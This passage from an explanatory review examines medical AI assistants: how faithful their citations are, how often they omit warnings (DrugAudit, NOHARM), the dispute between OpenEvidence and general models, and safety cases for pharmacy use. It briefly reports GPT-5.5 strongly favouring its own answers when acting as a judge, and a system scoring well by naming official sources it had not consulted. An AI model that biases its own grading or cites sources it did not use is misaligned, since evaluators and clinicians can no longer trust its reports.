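| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most of the failures, the answer included a detail that the quote didn't cover. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote contained the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. In another case, GLM-5.2 gave specific doses for two statins, but the quote named only the drugs.

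These faults are milder than SourceCheckup's figures suggest, though the two sets of numbers aren't comparable because SourceCheckup looked at whole pages. As the last column shows, the missing evidence was usually somewhere in the guideline sections the model had read. Outright contradictions were very rare, at 2 of about 7,000 claims with quotes. But a doctor can't check when to start the aspirin from the quote alone.

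The judge seems fairly reliable, since its judgements closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims. It was also one of the 14 models tested, but comparison with other judges showed no sign that it favoured itself. Another model had written the questions from the guidelines, so the answers were always in the library, which made the task easier for the models.

The library also made the models unlikely to present an association as a cause, because guidelines consist largely of recommendations. Zhang and colleagues looked for this error and found only 12 cases across all the models. The literature on long-term drug effects is full of associations, so a similar test on observational studies of PPIs would give models many more chances to make the error.

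### Original sources and the DrugAudit benchmark

A fact about a drug often passes through several sources. A database may copy a side effect from the label, and a website may copy it from the database. Each copy can lose a qualification or go out of date.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, tried to measure how often assistants cite original sources. DrugAudit, which they released in June, has 3,772 questions drawn from eight drug databases. To make a question, the researchers looked up a drug in a database and had Claude Opus 4.7 write a question whose answer was exactly the record that came back. For 383 of the questions, the reference answer draws on at least two databases.

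The primary-source rate gives each citation a weight. Official records and peer-reviewed papers count as 1, curated knowledge bases as 0.7, and secondary collections as 0.5. An answer's score is the average over its citations. If an answer cites an FDA label, the knowledge base DrugBank, and SIDER, a collection of side effects, its score is:

(1 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.73

DrugClaw, the researchers' own assistant, searches a fixed set of 57 drug-information tools and uses the open web only if they don't supply enough information. It searches once in its linear mode, while in its graph mode it maps claims to evidence and can search again if it rates the evidence insufficient.

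| Measure | DrugClaw, linear | DrugClaw, graph | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-source rate | 0.916 | 0.918 | 0.817 (GPT-5-mini, no search) |
| Faithfulness | 0.887 | 0.852 | 0.828 (ToolUniverse) |
| Correctness, according to an AI judge | 0.656 | 0.685 | 0.461 (DeepEvidence) |

DrugClaw led on every measure, but some of the measures show less than their names suggest. A model that did no searching came second on the primary-source rate, so a system can evidently score well on it by naming an official source it hasn't consulted.

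A citation passes the "faithfulness" test if it comes from the right database, even if it points to another drug's record. It also passes if its quoted text shares two significant words with the reference record or the reference answer. By that rule, "omeprazole does not cause fractures" would match "omeprazole may cause fractures", so passing doesn't show that the cited source supports the claim.

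The correctness scores cover only some of the answers, because the judge gave no usable verdict on 30% of the linear mode's answers and 47% of the graph mode's. DrugClaw still led on the paper's combined index when these answers were counted as wrong.

DrugClaw also declined to answer 41% to 48% of the questions. Wang and colleagues report that 91% to 97% of these refusals were right, because the reference answer was "no data". That figure excludes refusals without a usable verdict and is very unlikely to hold for all refusals. ToolUniverse declined 88% of the same questions, and at most 5% of those refusals were right, which means that few of the questions can have had "no data" as the reference answer.

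The design has a larger gap for anyone interested in long-term effects. Most reference answers come from a single record, so a system seldom has to weigh one study against another. If a question asked how many reports of dementia the FDA has received for people taking PPIs, a system would get full marks for the right number, even if it didn't mention that such a count can't show whether the drugs cause dementia. The questions that draw on several databases require a system to combine records, which is different from judging a conflict between them.

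The weights are also higher for original sources, which are not necessarily more reliable. A raw report of a suspected side effect counts as 1, while LiverTox, whose articles review the evidence on each drug, counts as 0.5. A paper in PubMed counts as 1 whether it describes one patient or 100,000.

### Whether the citations represent the evidence

Grades like those in OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade feature don't help here, because they cover only the studies that an answer cites. Both papers in the dementia example could receive good grades.

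To find which sources are missing, someone has to compare the citations with a fuller list. In a small comparison of this kind, the study of the GPT-4 tool found that medical librarians had also cited 19 of the tool's 60 real references. A low overlap isn't necessarily a fault, since two good searches can find different papers that support the same conclusion.

A better test would check whether a tool's citations lean one way. Researchers could take a recent systematic review, record what each included study found, and see which of those studies the tool cites. Suppose a review includes 20 studies, ten of which found harm, and an answer cites four, none of which did. If the tool had picked four of the 20 at random, the chance of this would be:

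(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) × (7/17) = 0.04

One such answer could be due to chance, or there could be a good reason to prefer those four. The same one-sided selection across dozens of drugs would be hard to justify. Polzak, Jung and their colleagues compared systems' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews to test whether they were right, but did not test whether the systems' citations were a fair selection.

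### Whether readers check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a randomised experiment with 303 members of the public. Each person asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations saw random links taken from other people's questions.

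People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations did not raise trust more than one. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones. The researchers report that random links still raised trust overall, but not when people checked them. When people had checked the random links, the answers scored 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations.

People checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and a check meant only moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. They presumably read the sources even less often. But the questions could be about anything, and people may be more careful when the answer is about a medicine they are about to take.

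The evidence about clinicians is less direct. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers, and randomly assigned about a third of them to see the citations too. The preferences favoured OpenEvidence and were much the same with or without citations. This doesn't show that citations have no effect on trust, because both answers in a pair always appeared in the same format.

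Physicians who saw only the text rated one answer's sources above another's, presumably going by how the answer was written. Physicians who rated the same pair barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify, with an agreement score of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The median comparison took about two minutes, which leaves little time to read papers.

Showing the source text may help. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that displays the relevant guideline text beside its answer. UroBot scored 84% for how well the urologists could verify its sources, against 35% for ChatGPT, and they trusted it more. But UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often, at 73% against 50%, so the citations may not be why the urologists trusted it more.

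Primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said they checked answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, or tested them by challenging the model with further questions. Some looked at the references, which gave them a sense of security.

A clinician's ability to review the basis of a recommendation matters both legally and practically, but checking it properly takes time. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking AI answers. At two minutes per source, a doctor would need more than an hour to check the 33 citations in a typical answer from the OpenEvidence audit.

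Gizmodo reports that most doctors NBC News interviewed about OpenEvidence said they open the sources only when a result is unexpected. This is a sensible way to catch a strange dose, but it works poorly for missing warnings because an answer that omits one usually looks ordinary.

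## Tests of the tools clinicians use

Some missing warnings matter far more than others. To measure how dangerous an omission is, researchers need to know what the answer should have contained and what could happen to the patient without it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) determined both for 100 cases in *First, do NOHARM*. They posted the study in December 2025 and heavily revised it in mid-2026, with newer models and different figures, so published accounts of it don't always agree. The later version is the better guide to current tools.

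### How NOHARM scores harm

NOHARM stands for Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers changed details to hide the patients' identities and kept ten cases in each of ten specialties. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Each change produces a variant of the case, so the test has 1,100 tasks including the originals.

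In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose is due in two weeks and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra drugs to prevent another reaction.

To grade such answers, the researchers had language models propose actions a doctor might take in each case, sensible or not. Physicians narrowed these to 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option from 1 to 9, which gave 12,747 ratings.

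| Rating | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate, and leaving it out could cause severe harm | 24 |
| 8 | Appropriate, and leaving it out could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 7 | Appropriate, and leaving it out could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | 1/3 |
| 3 | Inappropriate, and doing it could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 2 | Inappropriate, and doing it could cause moderate harm | 8 |
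| 1 | Inappropriate, and doing it could cause severe harm | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. If they disagreed, it drops to moderate.

The weights make a serious omission expensive. Suppose a case has four appropriate actions: stop a drug that is damaging the patient's kidneys (24), order a blood test (8), give advice on diet (1) and arrange a follow-up visit (1). An answer that includes everything except stopping the drug covers three of the four actions, but its weighted recall is:

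(8 + 1 + 1) / (24 + 8 + 1 + 1) = 10/34 = 29%

If the answer recommends nothing inappropriate, its precision is 100%. The main score, F1, combines precision and recall and comes to 0.45. Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 because those weights kept the ranking of systems stable. Nobody has shown that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

Software built on Gemini models did the marking. It agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another.

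### What general models and clinical tools left out

The main analysis covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and this share tended to be larger for weaker systems.

For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing at all, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Such an adviser commits every possible omission, so a severe omission must be possible in only about 37% of cases. If most of the worst model's errors were omissions, it made a severe omission in roughly half of those cases. The best system did so in at most about 8% of them.

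These are rates of potential harm on selected cases, and they don't show how often patients are harmed. The marking was also strict, and the software often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the patient's own doctor. That objection is weaker for severe omissions, because three physicians had to agree on the danger.

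The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. AMBOSS, a medical reference company, advertises that its assistant had the lowest of all, 2.9%. But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four, so the result doesn't show that AMBOSS is safer than the other three.

NOHARM compares whole products, so it doesn't isolate how much search contributes to the clinical tools' lead over general models. The companies behind the tools also give their models detailed instructions for giving medical advice. When the researchers added a prompt asking for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, perhaps because the tools already had better instructions. The clinical tools stayed ahead with every prompt, and their performance fell less when irrelevant details of a case changed. A good library may well explain some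 of this advantage, but Kim and colleagues found that a standard search brought no overall benefit, which is a reason not to assume that the library explains all of it.

The study did not evaluate citations. An assistant could therefore do well on NOHARM and still attach its advice to the wrong papers.

### What AI help did not fix

Doctors can add what an assistant leaves out. Wu and colleagues tested how well the two work together in a randomised study of 101 American generalists, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the cases. For two they could use web searches and reference works but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The researchers varied the order and marked the plans against the same lists of options.

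Physicians wrote modestly better plans when they had access to AI, but their plans still scored lower than those the leading models wrote on their own.

One reason is that many physicians hardly used the GPT-5.4 assistant. Only 72 of the 101 ever sent it a message, and those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case. The physicians who used AI scored much higher than those who didn't, but they may have been more skilled or had easier cases.

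GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. Physicians also included appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. The physicians' plans with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions added would have scored higher than either did alone.

That calculation probably overstates what doctors should have done. The ratings covered medical harm to the patient but ignored cost, and a busy doctor may have good reason to skip a test of slight benefit. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician whom Spichak interviewed, said it would be "crazy" and a huge waste of resources to follow every recommendation from OpenEvidence for every patient. Still, the trial gives reason to doubt that a doctor's review will repair an incomplete answer. These doctors left out items even when they were on the screen, and a doctor whose assistant never mentions a contraindication is less likely to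 catch it.

A second model can catch some omissions. Wu and colleagues had one model review another's answer, and the result improved when the reviewer was a strong model. This worked better than having a model review its own answer, by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

GPT-5.4 is a general model, so the trial gives little direct evidence about tools that search the literature. In the cases where physicians could use any resource, only some of the resources they chose were associated with higher scores, and the physicians weren't randomly assigned to them. OpenEvidence (2026) announced in a July press release that physicians in an independent Stanford-Harvard study, apparently this one, had chosen its product more often than all other AI chatbots combined. That choice is evidence that the product is popular, but not that it improved the physicians' plans.

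### Two studies with opposite results

Two other studies published in June 2026 compared clinical tools with general models and had conflicting results. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, who work mainly at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, posted the first as a preprint in 2025, titled *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. After peer review, *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version as *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. The second is the comparison by Feng and colleagues in which physicians preferred OpenEvidence.

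| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100 that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT | 620 that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence |
| Other questions | 500 from MedQA (a set of licensing-exam questions) and 500 from HealthBench | 187 from HealthBench |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
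| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to clinical tools | By hand, through the website | Through a direct software connection |
| Graders of the real questions | 12 physicians, three for each answer | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Measure | A score from 1 to 4 for each answer | Which of two answers is better |
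| Better rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

The general models could search the web in both studies, so the studies compared products that search the open web with products that search a selected library. They can't show what search adds to a model.

The general models averaged 3.52 to 3.62 out of 4 on the hospital's questions, according to the *Nature Medicine* paper's *Peer Review File* (2026). OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 and UpToDate Expert AI 3.17. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, though they often scored the same answer slightly differently. The researchers found no significant difference in harmful content or invented facts.

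OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the physicians' four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three (correctness, completeness and safety), so its style explains part of the gap. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the questions, against 1% to 3% for most of the others. Refusals presumably scored low on completeness, although refusing may have been right when the publisher's articles didn't cover the question.

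Feng and colleagues calculated a "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For example, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and tied in the rest, a win difference of 30.3 points. In the main analysis without citations, OpenEvidence's win difference against all three general models was 24.7 points for accuracy and 30.9 for completeness. When only "much better" counted as a win, these figures fell to 9.6 and 17.3.

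### Why the results differ

Each study took its real questions from users of one kind of product, and that kind of product performed best. Clinicians choose a tool to suit the question, as Adam Rodman does, so each set is likely to contain more of the questions that product answers well.

This can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench. Vishwanath and colleagues again found the general models ahead, while Feng and colleagues again found OpenEvidence ahead, though by less than on its own users' questions (14.1 points for accuracy). Vishwanath and colleagues had three AI models apply a marking scheme to the HealthBench answers, whereas Feng and colleagues asked physicians which answer they preferred.

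AI judges are a doubtful substitute for physicians. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and all three ranked the systems somewhat differently from the physicians. But the AI judges generally ranked OpenEvidence first, so a simple bias against clinical tools doesn't explain the *Nature Medicine* result either.

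How the researchers accessed the tools may matter more. Wu and colleagues tested several clinical products both by hand and through a software connection, and the products scored lower by hand every time. The tests took place on different dates, which may explain some of the difference. Vishwanath and colleagues had to type their questions into the websites because, they say, the clinical tools offered no public software connection. That could have put the tools at a disadvantage, but most doctors use them the same way. The products had also changed between studies. Vishwanath and colleagues last tested OpenEvidence in February 2026, and Feng and colleagues tested it in June.

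Neither study detects omissions well. Vishwanath and colleagues asked physicians to score completeness without a list of the facts each answer needed. Feng and colleagues asked which answer was more complete, so one answer could win even if both left out the same warning. Length also influenced the physicians. A long answer can look complete to a doctor who spends two minutes on it. Every system tended to win on completeness when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer 83.4% of the time. OpenEvidence led in both cases, but its win difference for completeness was 54.6 points when its answer was longer and 12.1 when it was shorter.

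### The dispute over interests and methods

OpenEvidence attacked the *Nature Medicine* paper as soon as it appeared. In a LinkedIn post that Kucharski quotes in *Benchmark bickering*, the company first objected that the general models may have seen the test questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that the company also accused the researchers of bias. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. The company said that the researchers had wanted access to its software for a competing product and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after OpenEvidence refused.

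Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and its institution required. He declined to comment further, so the allegation remains unresolved.

The contamination objection is fair for MedQA and HealthBench, which are public. The journal's reviewers had raised it before publication. One of them also pointed out that an OpenAI model had marked the answers to HealthBench, OpenAI's own test, and that another OpenAI model had come top. In reply, the researchers replaced the single AI marker with three from different companies and added the 100 hospital questions, which had never been public. The reviewer still thought the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence. That seems right, and contamination can't explain those ratings.

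OpenEvidence still uses MedQA. In September, three months after the dispute began, its Darwin model became the first to score 100% on the test (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). If contamination makes MedQA a poor test of GPT-5.2, then MedQA is a poor test of Darwin too.

The makers of UpToDate objected that the sample of real questions was small, that nobody could reproduce the result, and that the physicians had no reference answers to mark against. The researchers had published their marking scheme and some sample questions, but not the full set. Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, which makes their work easier to check.

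However, OpenEvidence was heavily involved in the Feng study. It supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, and emailed and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 it contacted, only 149 (1.2%) finished. About half of those already had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured it more strongly than the others did (33.8 points against 22.6 for accuracy). None of the researchers works for the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Two of the researchers, Vishal Patel and Anupam Jena, also wrote October's *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence's users with Samuel Finlayson, one of the company's contacts for the Feng study.

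NOHARM may be the best tiebreaker, because it used neither company's questions and marked answers against a list. Its results favour the clinical tools. Several of its lead researchers do paid work for Google or Google DeepMind, so this result goes against their most obvious interest. Overall, the better clinical tools are probably at least as good as general models for consultations like these, but the evidence for a large advantage is weak.

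### Earlier studies of OpenEvidence

The evidence was even more limited before 2026. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, searched for peer-reviewed studies up to January 2026 and found 11. Eight focused on OpenEvidence and three used it as a comparison. Two reviewers independently assessed each study's risk of bias.

The tool didn't invent citations, and it did best on structured questions that guidelines cover. Its accuracy varied on complex cases, and it sometimes misinterpreted a source it had cited correctly. The later audit of OpenEvidence's references also found no confirmed fabrications, but it didn't examine whether the sources were interpreted correctly.

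The reviewers also report that OpenEvidence often reinforced a clinician's decision without changing it. That is harmless if the decision was right, but if the doctor has forgotten a drug interaction, an answer that supports the original plan without mentioning the interaction makes the doctor more confident in that plan.

They judge the evidence "still thin" for such a widely used product, because the studies were few and either limited in scope or confined to narrow areas of medicine. The company also keeps updating the tool, so a result from 2024 may not describe the version a doctor uses today, and the studies from June will soon have the same problem.

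### Tests marked by pharmacists

Pharmacists answer drug questions as part of their job, so they can judge well what an answer should contain. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes the only two studies of OpenEvidence on drug information that its PubMed search found.

Ipema and colleagues gave five chatbots 30 questions that drug-information pharmacists had already answered. Three pharmacists marked the answers out of 25 for completeness, freedom from false information, supporting evidence, appropriateness and relevance. OpenEvidence had the highest average score among the chatbots, at 17.82, followed by ChatGPT at 15.72. The drug-information pharmacists' answers scored significantly higher than those of every chatbot.

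The total score combines completeness with accuracy, so it can't show what OpenEvidence left out. Each quality is scored out of five, so an answer with one point for completeness and full marks for everything else would get 21, well above OpenEvidence's average. Completeness needs its own score, as in the German test of Copilot and Gemini on cancer drugs.

In the second study, Surbaugh and Moeller tested OpenEvidence and ChatGPT on dosing long-acting antipsychotic injections. The questions covered how to start the injections and what to do after a missed one. OpenEvidence was right 95% of the time and ChatGPT 40%. OpenEvidence made only one error, which implies that there were only about 20 questions. With 19 right out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 75% to nearly 100%.

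Most of the tools' errors were on questions about missed doses, where the right advice can depend on how late the patient is. But a pharmacist can look up the answers even to these questions. The test measured accuracy on doses, and an assistant could pass it without mentioning any of the harms that may follow years of treatment.

### Patient outcomes and long-term effects

None of these studies measured whether patients did better or worse because their doctor used an assistant. Wu and colleagues came closest by randomising access to AI, but they scored written plans for reconstructed cases. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

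Rodman, a senior author on the NOHARM study, sees OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference materials and told Spichak that nobody necessarily expects those to affect outcomes. That standard is reasonable for a tool that looks up a dose but too low for one that recommends whether to continue a treatment, because a doctor may follow the recommendation and that may affect the patient.

The studies also don't report separate results for answers about long-term drug effects. NOHARM's cases are mostly about what to do next for an outpatient. Its lists could cover a late harm, perhaps through advice to review an old prescription, but a single score for each case doesn't show how often systems missed such harms.

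Feng and colleagues' material is more suitable. The most common theme of their questions was treatment and toxicity, and one question was whether statins, which lower cholesterol, influence cognitive decline in older adults. The physicians' preferences can't show whether either answer included the length of the studies or described the people in them. But the questions and answers are public, so other researchers could select those about long-term use and check each answer for the population, duration, absolute risk and gaps in the evidence.

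## Building the case that an assistant is safe enough

Even after a careful count of missing facts, a hospital would still have to decide whether its pharmacists should use the tool. Engineers who face similar decisions about reactors and aircraft write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### What goes into a safety case

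A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use. The claim "this assistant is safe" is too broad to test, because a tool that suits a pharmacist who reads the sources may be dangerous for a patient deciding alone whether to stop a drug. The safety case needs a narrower claim, which its writers split into premises, giving evidence for each. They also look for defeaters, which *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) defines as reasons that challenge a claim. Suppose a company argues that its assistant is accurate because it scored 95% on a licensing exam. One defeater is that pharmacists don't ask exam questions, so the company has to test the assistant on real questions or narrow its claim.

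The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to show how it will meet it. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but are frank about their record. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed that writing one can turn into a paper exercise. Critics also note that nobody has robust evidence that requiring safety cases makes an industry safer. The better argument for them is that writing one exposes assumptions people made without noticing, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts it, so that outsiders can challenge them.

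English hospitals already do something similar for software. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes workshops in which staff look for hazards, a log of what they find, and a clinical safety case report, with a clinical safety officer responsible for the process. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) explains that this process is harder to apply to language models because they can answer the same question differently each time, whereas older medical software was predictable.

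*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) works through part of a safety case for the AI Clinician, a system that suggests doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The researchers defined four hazards, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure little or no fluid and no drug to raise it, and searched for them at 984,269 points in intensive-care records. The doctors' decisions met the definition of a hazard 21,489 times and the system's suggestions 20,079 times. After the researchers retrained the system with a penalty for hazardous choices, its count fell to 18,929.

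The study is a good model because the researchers named the dangers before they measured them. But while software can find low blood pressure in a patient's record, finding a warning that is missing from an answer requires someone who knows it should be there.

### An argument for a pharmacist's assistant

One possible safety claim is that "this assistant can support a pharmacist answering questions about long-term drug effects". For example, doctors might send questions about medicines to a hospital service, where the assistant searches and drafts, and a pharmacist checks the sources and writes the reply. The claim depends on six premises, and it doesn't cover patients who use the assistant on their own or a pharmacist with no time to open a paper.

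The case depends on the premise that the library covers the subject. Pharmacists could test this by listing perhaps 200 known late harms from labels, safety notices and systematic reviews, then checking whether any document in the library states each one. They should write the list without looking at the library, because otherwise they will tend to list what it already contains. If the library lacks a serious harm, the premise fails for that drug. For example, a library containing only US labels would have lacked a warning about semaglutide's risk to sight for some time, because those labels were slow to add one.

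The case then depends on the retriever finding the right passages, however the doctor words the question. Testers can ask about each harm in several ways and measure how many of the necessary facts the retrieved passages support. Small changes in wording can make retrieval fail. SmartGuideline, a British assistant that searches national guidelines and some drug information, could answer a question about leg ulcers that asked for "signs that indicate need for referral", but gave no answer when asked for "referral criteria". This example comes from the *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, in which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, describes tests it ran with companies.

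The answer must keep the qualifications that came with the evidence. Graders can check whether it states how long a study lasted and what kind of people took part. They can also change a source's follow-up from ten years to one and see whether the answer changes. They need to run each question several times. SmartGuideline's developers ran 1,000 questions ten times each, and the answers scored 94% and 97% on two automatic measures of similarity in meaning. Those scores are weak evidence that the answers kept their qualifications, because an answer that omits "over about three years" is still very similar to the full one.

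The assistant has to say so when evidence is missing. Testers can remove the documents that answer a question, ask the question again, and count how often the assistant reports that it found nothing. They also need to ask questions that the library does answer, because otherwise an assistant that always declined would get a perfect score. A reply of "no known risk" after the relevant papers were removed would show that the assistant does not meet this requirement.

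The pharmacist has to be able to catch the errors that remain. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* notes that safety arguments about the AI alone don't fully address how clinicians work with it. Researchers could plant omissions in practice enquiries, give them to pharmacists with a normal workload and count how many omissions the pharmacists notice. The physicians in the NOHARM trial left out useful advice that was on the screen, so a developer can't assume that a professional will correct the answer.

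The case also depends on the premise that somebody controls changes to the assistant, because a new model, a different prompt or a new batch of papers can invalidate any of the earlier results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. A log of versions and retests would support this premise, but the premise fails if the supplier can replace the underlying model without telling the hospital.

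### Which premises researchers have tested

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Miao and colleagues (August 2026), reviews how researchers test retrieval systems in health care. The team found 157 studies from January 2024 to May 2026 and recorded what each measured. Their categories don't match the six premises exactly, so the table pairs each premise with the closest category.

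| Premise | Closest category in the review | Studies out of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| The library covers the subject | None | Not counted |
| Retrieval finds what matters | Separate test of the retrieved evidence | 47 (29.9%) |
| The answer keeps the qualifications | Whether the retrieved evidence supports the answer | 41 (26.1%) |
| The assistant states gaps | Handling of conflicting evidence | 9 (5.7%) |
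| The user can detect errors | Pilot in a workflow or study with users | 17 (10.8%) |
| Someone controls changes | Real-world use or monitoring after release | 3 (1.9%) |

Even these figures make the field look better than it is. Only 12 studies checked whether the citations were correct. Of the 17 studies that involved a workflow or users, five tested retrieval separately and one tested how the system handled conflicting studies. Zhao and colleagues warn that an accurate answer can be unsafe if it omits a warning, but none of their main categories includes omissions.

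Some of the grading is also hard to trust. Of the 94 studies that used human graders, 26 reported how well the graders agreed. Of the 41 that used an AI judge, 15 reported any safeguard against its biases.

The review covers only research published in English, and a company may well have run more tests than it has published. A hospital can ask to see any unpublished tests. If the company has only a score for final answers, neither it nor the hospital will know which premise of the safety case to fix when an answer is wrong.

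### A record for one hazard

The hazard log breaks the argument down into particular dangers. The entry below shows how it might cover partial evidence presented as complete, using the example of amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the liver, lungs and thyroid.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | A doctor asks which checks a patient needs during years on amiodarone. The answer recommends liver tests and leaves out the lungs and thyroid. |
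| Cause | The retriever selects only passages about the liver, and the model writes as if they covered every organ. |
| Effect on the patient | Nobody watches for lung damage, which may become permanent or fatal before a doctor finds it. |
| Severity | Severe |
| Likelihood | Unknown until testers measure it |
| Controls | The software always retrieves the drug's whole label, searches for each major organ and lists what it searched. The pharmacist checks the draft against a standard list. |
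| Test of the controls | Pharmacists grade answers against lists of necessary facts, and other pharmacists try to find omissions planted in practice enquiries. |
| Remaining doubt | The lists can't include a late harm that nobody has discovered. |

Several things have to go wrong before the patient comes to harm, and testers can estimate each. Suppose the retrieved text lacks an important warning for 10% of questions, the assistant fails to state the gap in half of those cases, and the pharmacist misses 60% of the omissions that remain. The omission then reaches the doctor in 3% of replies:

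0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.03

These figures are invented. If testers measure each step on a different set of questions, they can't just multiply the averages, because the steps tend to fail together. For example, the library may have few documents on a little-used drug, which may also be one of the drugs the pharmacist knows least about. Testers therefore also have to run the whole process on the same questions. They would still need to estimate how often such a reply injures someone. *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework for assessing the novel scope* proposes simulating the path from a model's error to the harm, which at least requires people to write down their guesses.

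The tests of SmartGuideline show how much a risk rating depends on the definition of the hazard. In the later round, doctors checked 436 answers from SmartGuideline and 436 from ChatGPT-4o. They found no invented or unfaithful statements from SmartGuideline and 23 from ChatGPT-4o. They also found five omissions from SmartGuideline and three from ChatGPT-4o. The team multiplied scores for severity and likelihood, which gave SmartGuideline a low risk score of 2 and ChatGPT-4o a high risk score of 9.

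In this test, an "omission" meant that the tool gave no answer although it had the information. The report gives these cases the lowest severity, on the grounds that a doctor who receives nothing has nothing to act on. An answer that covered the liver and left out the lungs would not have counted as an omission. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that participants in a related workshop thought missing information can be as harmful as invented information, especially when clinicians don't know that anything is missing. A hospital should log "no answer" and "incomplete answer" as separate hazards.

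The participants also complained that current risk frameworks leave out how well users can detect an AI's errors. Engineers can account for this with failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which lists the ways a system can fail and ranks them by severity and frequency, and in many versions also by how hard they are to detect. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to clinical text written by language models. A detection score would rank the missing lung checks above an absurd dose of the same severity, because a pharmacist would probably spot the dose.

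### How many test questions are enough

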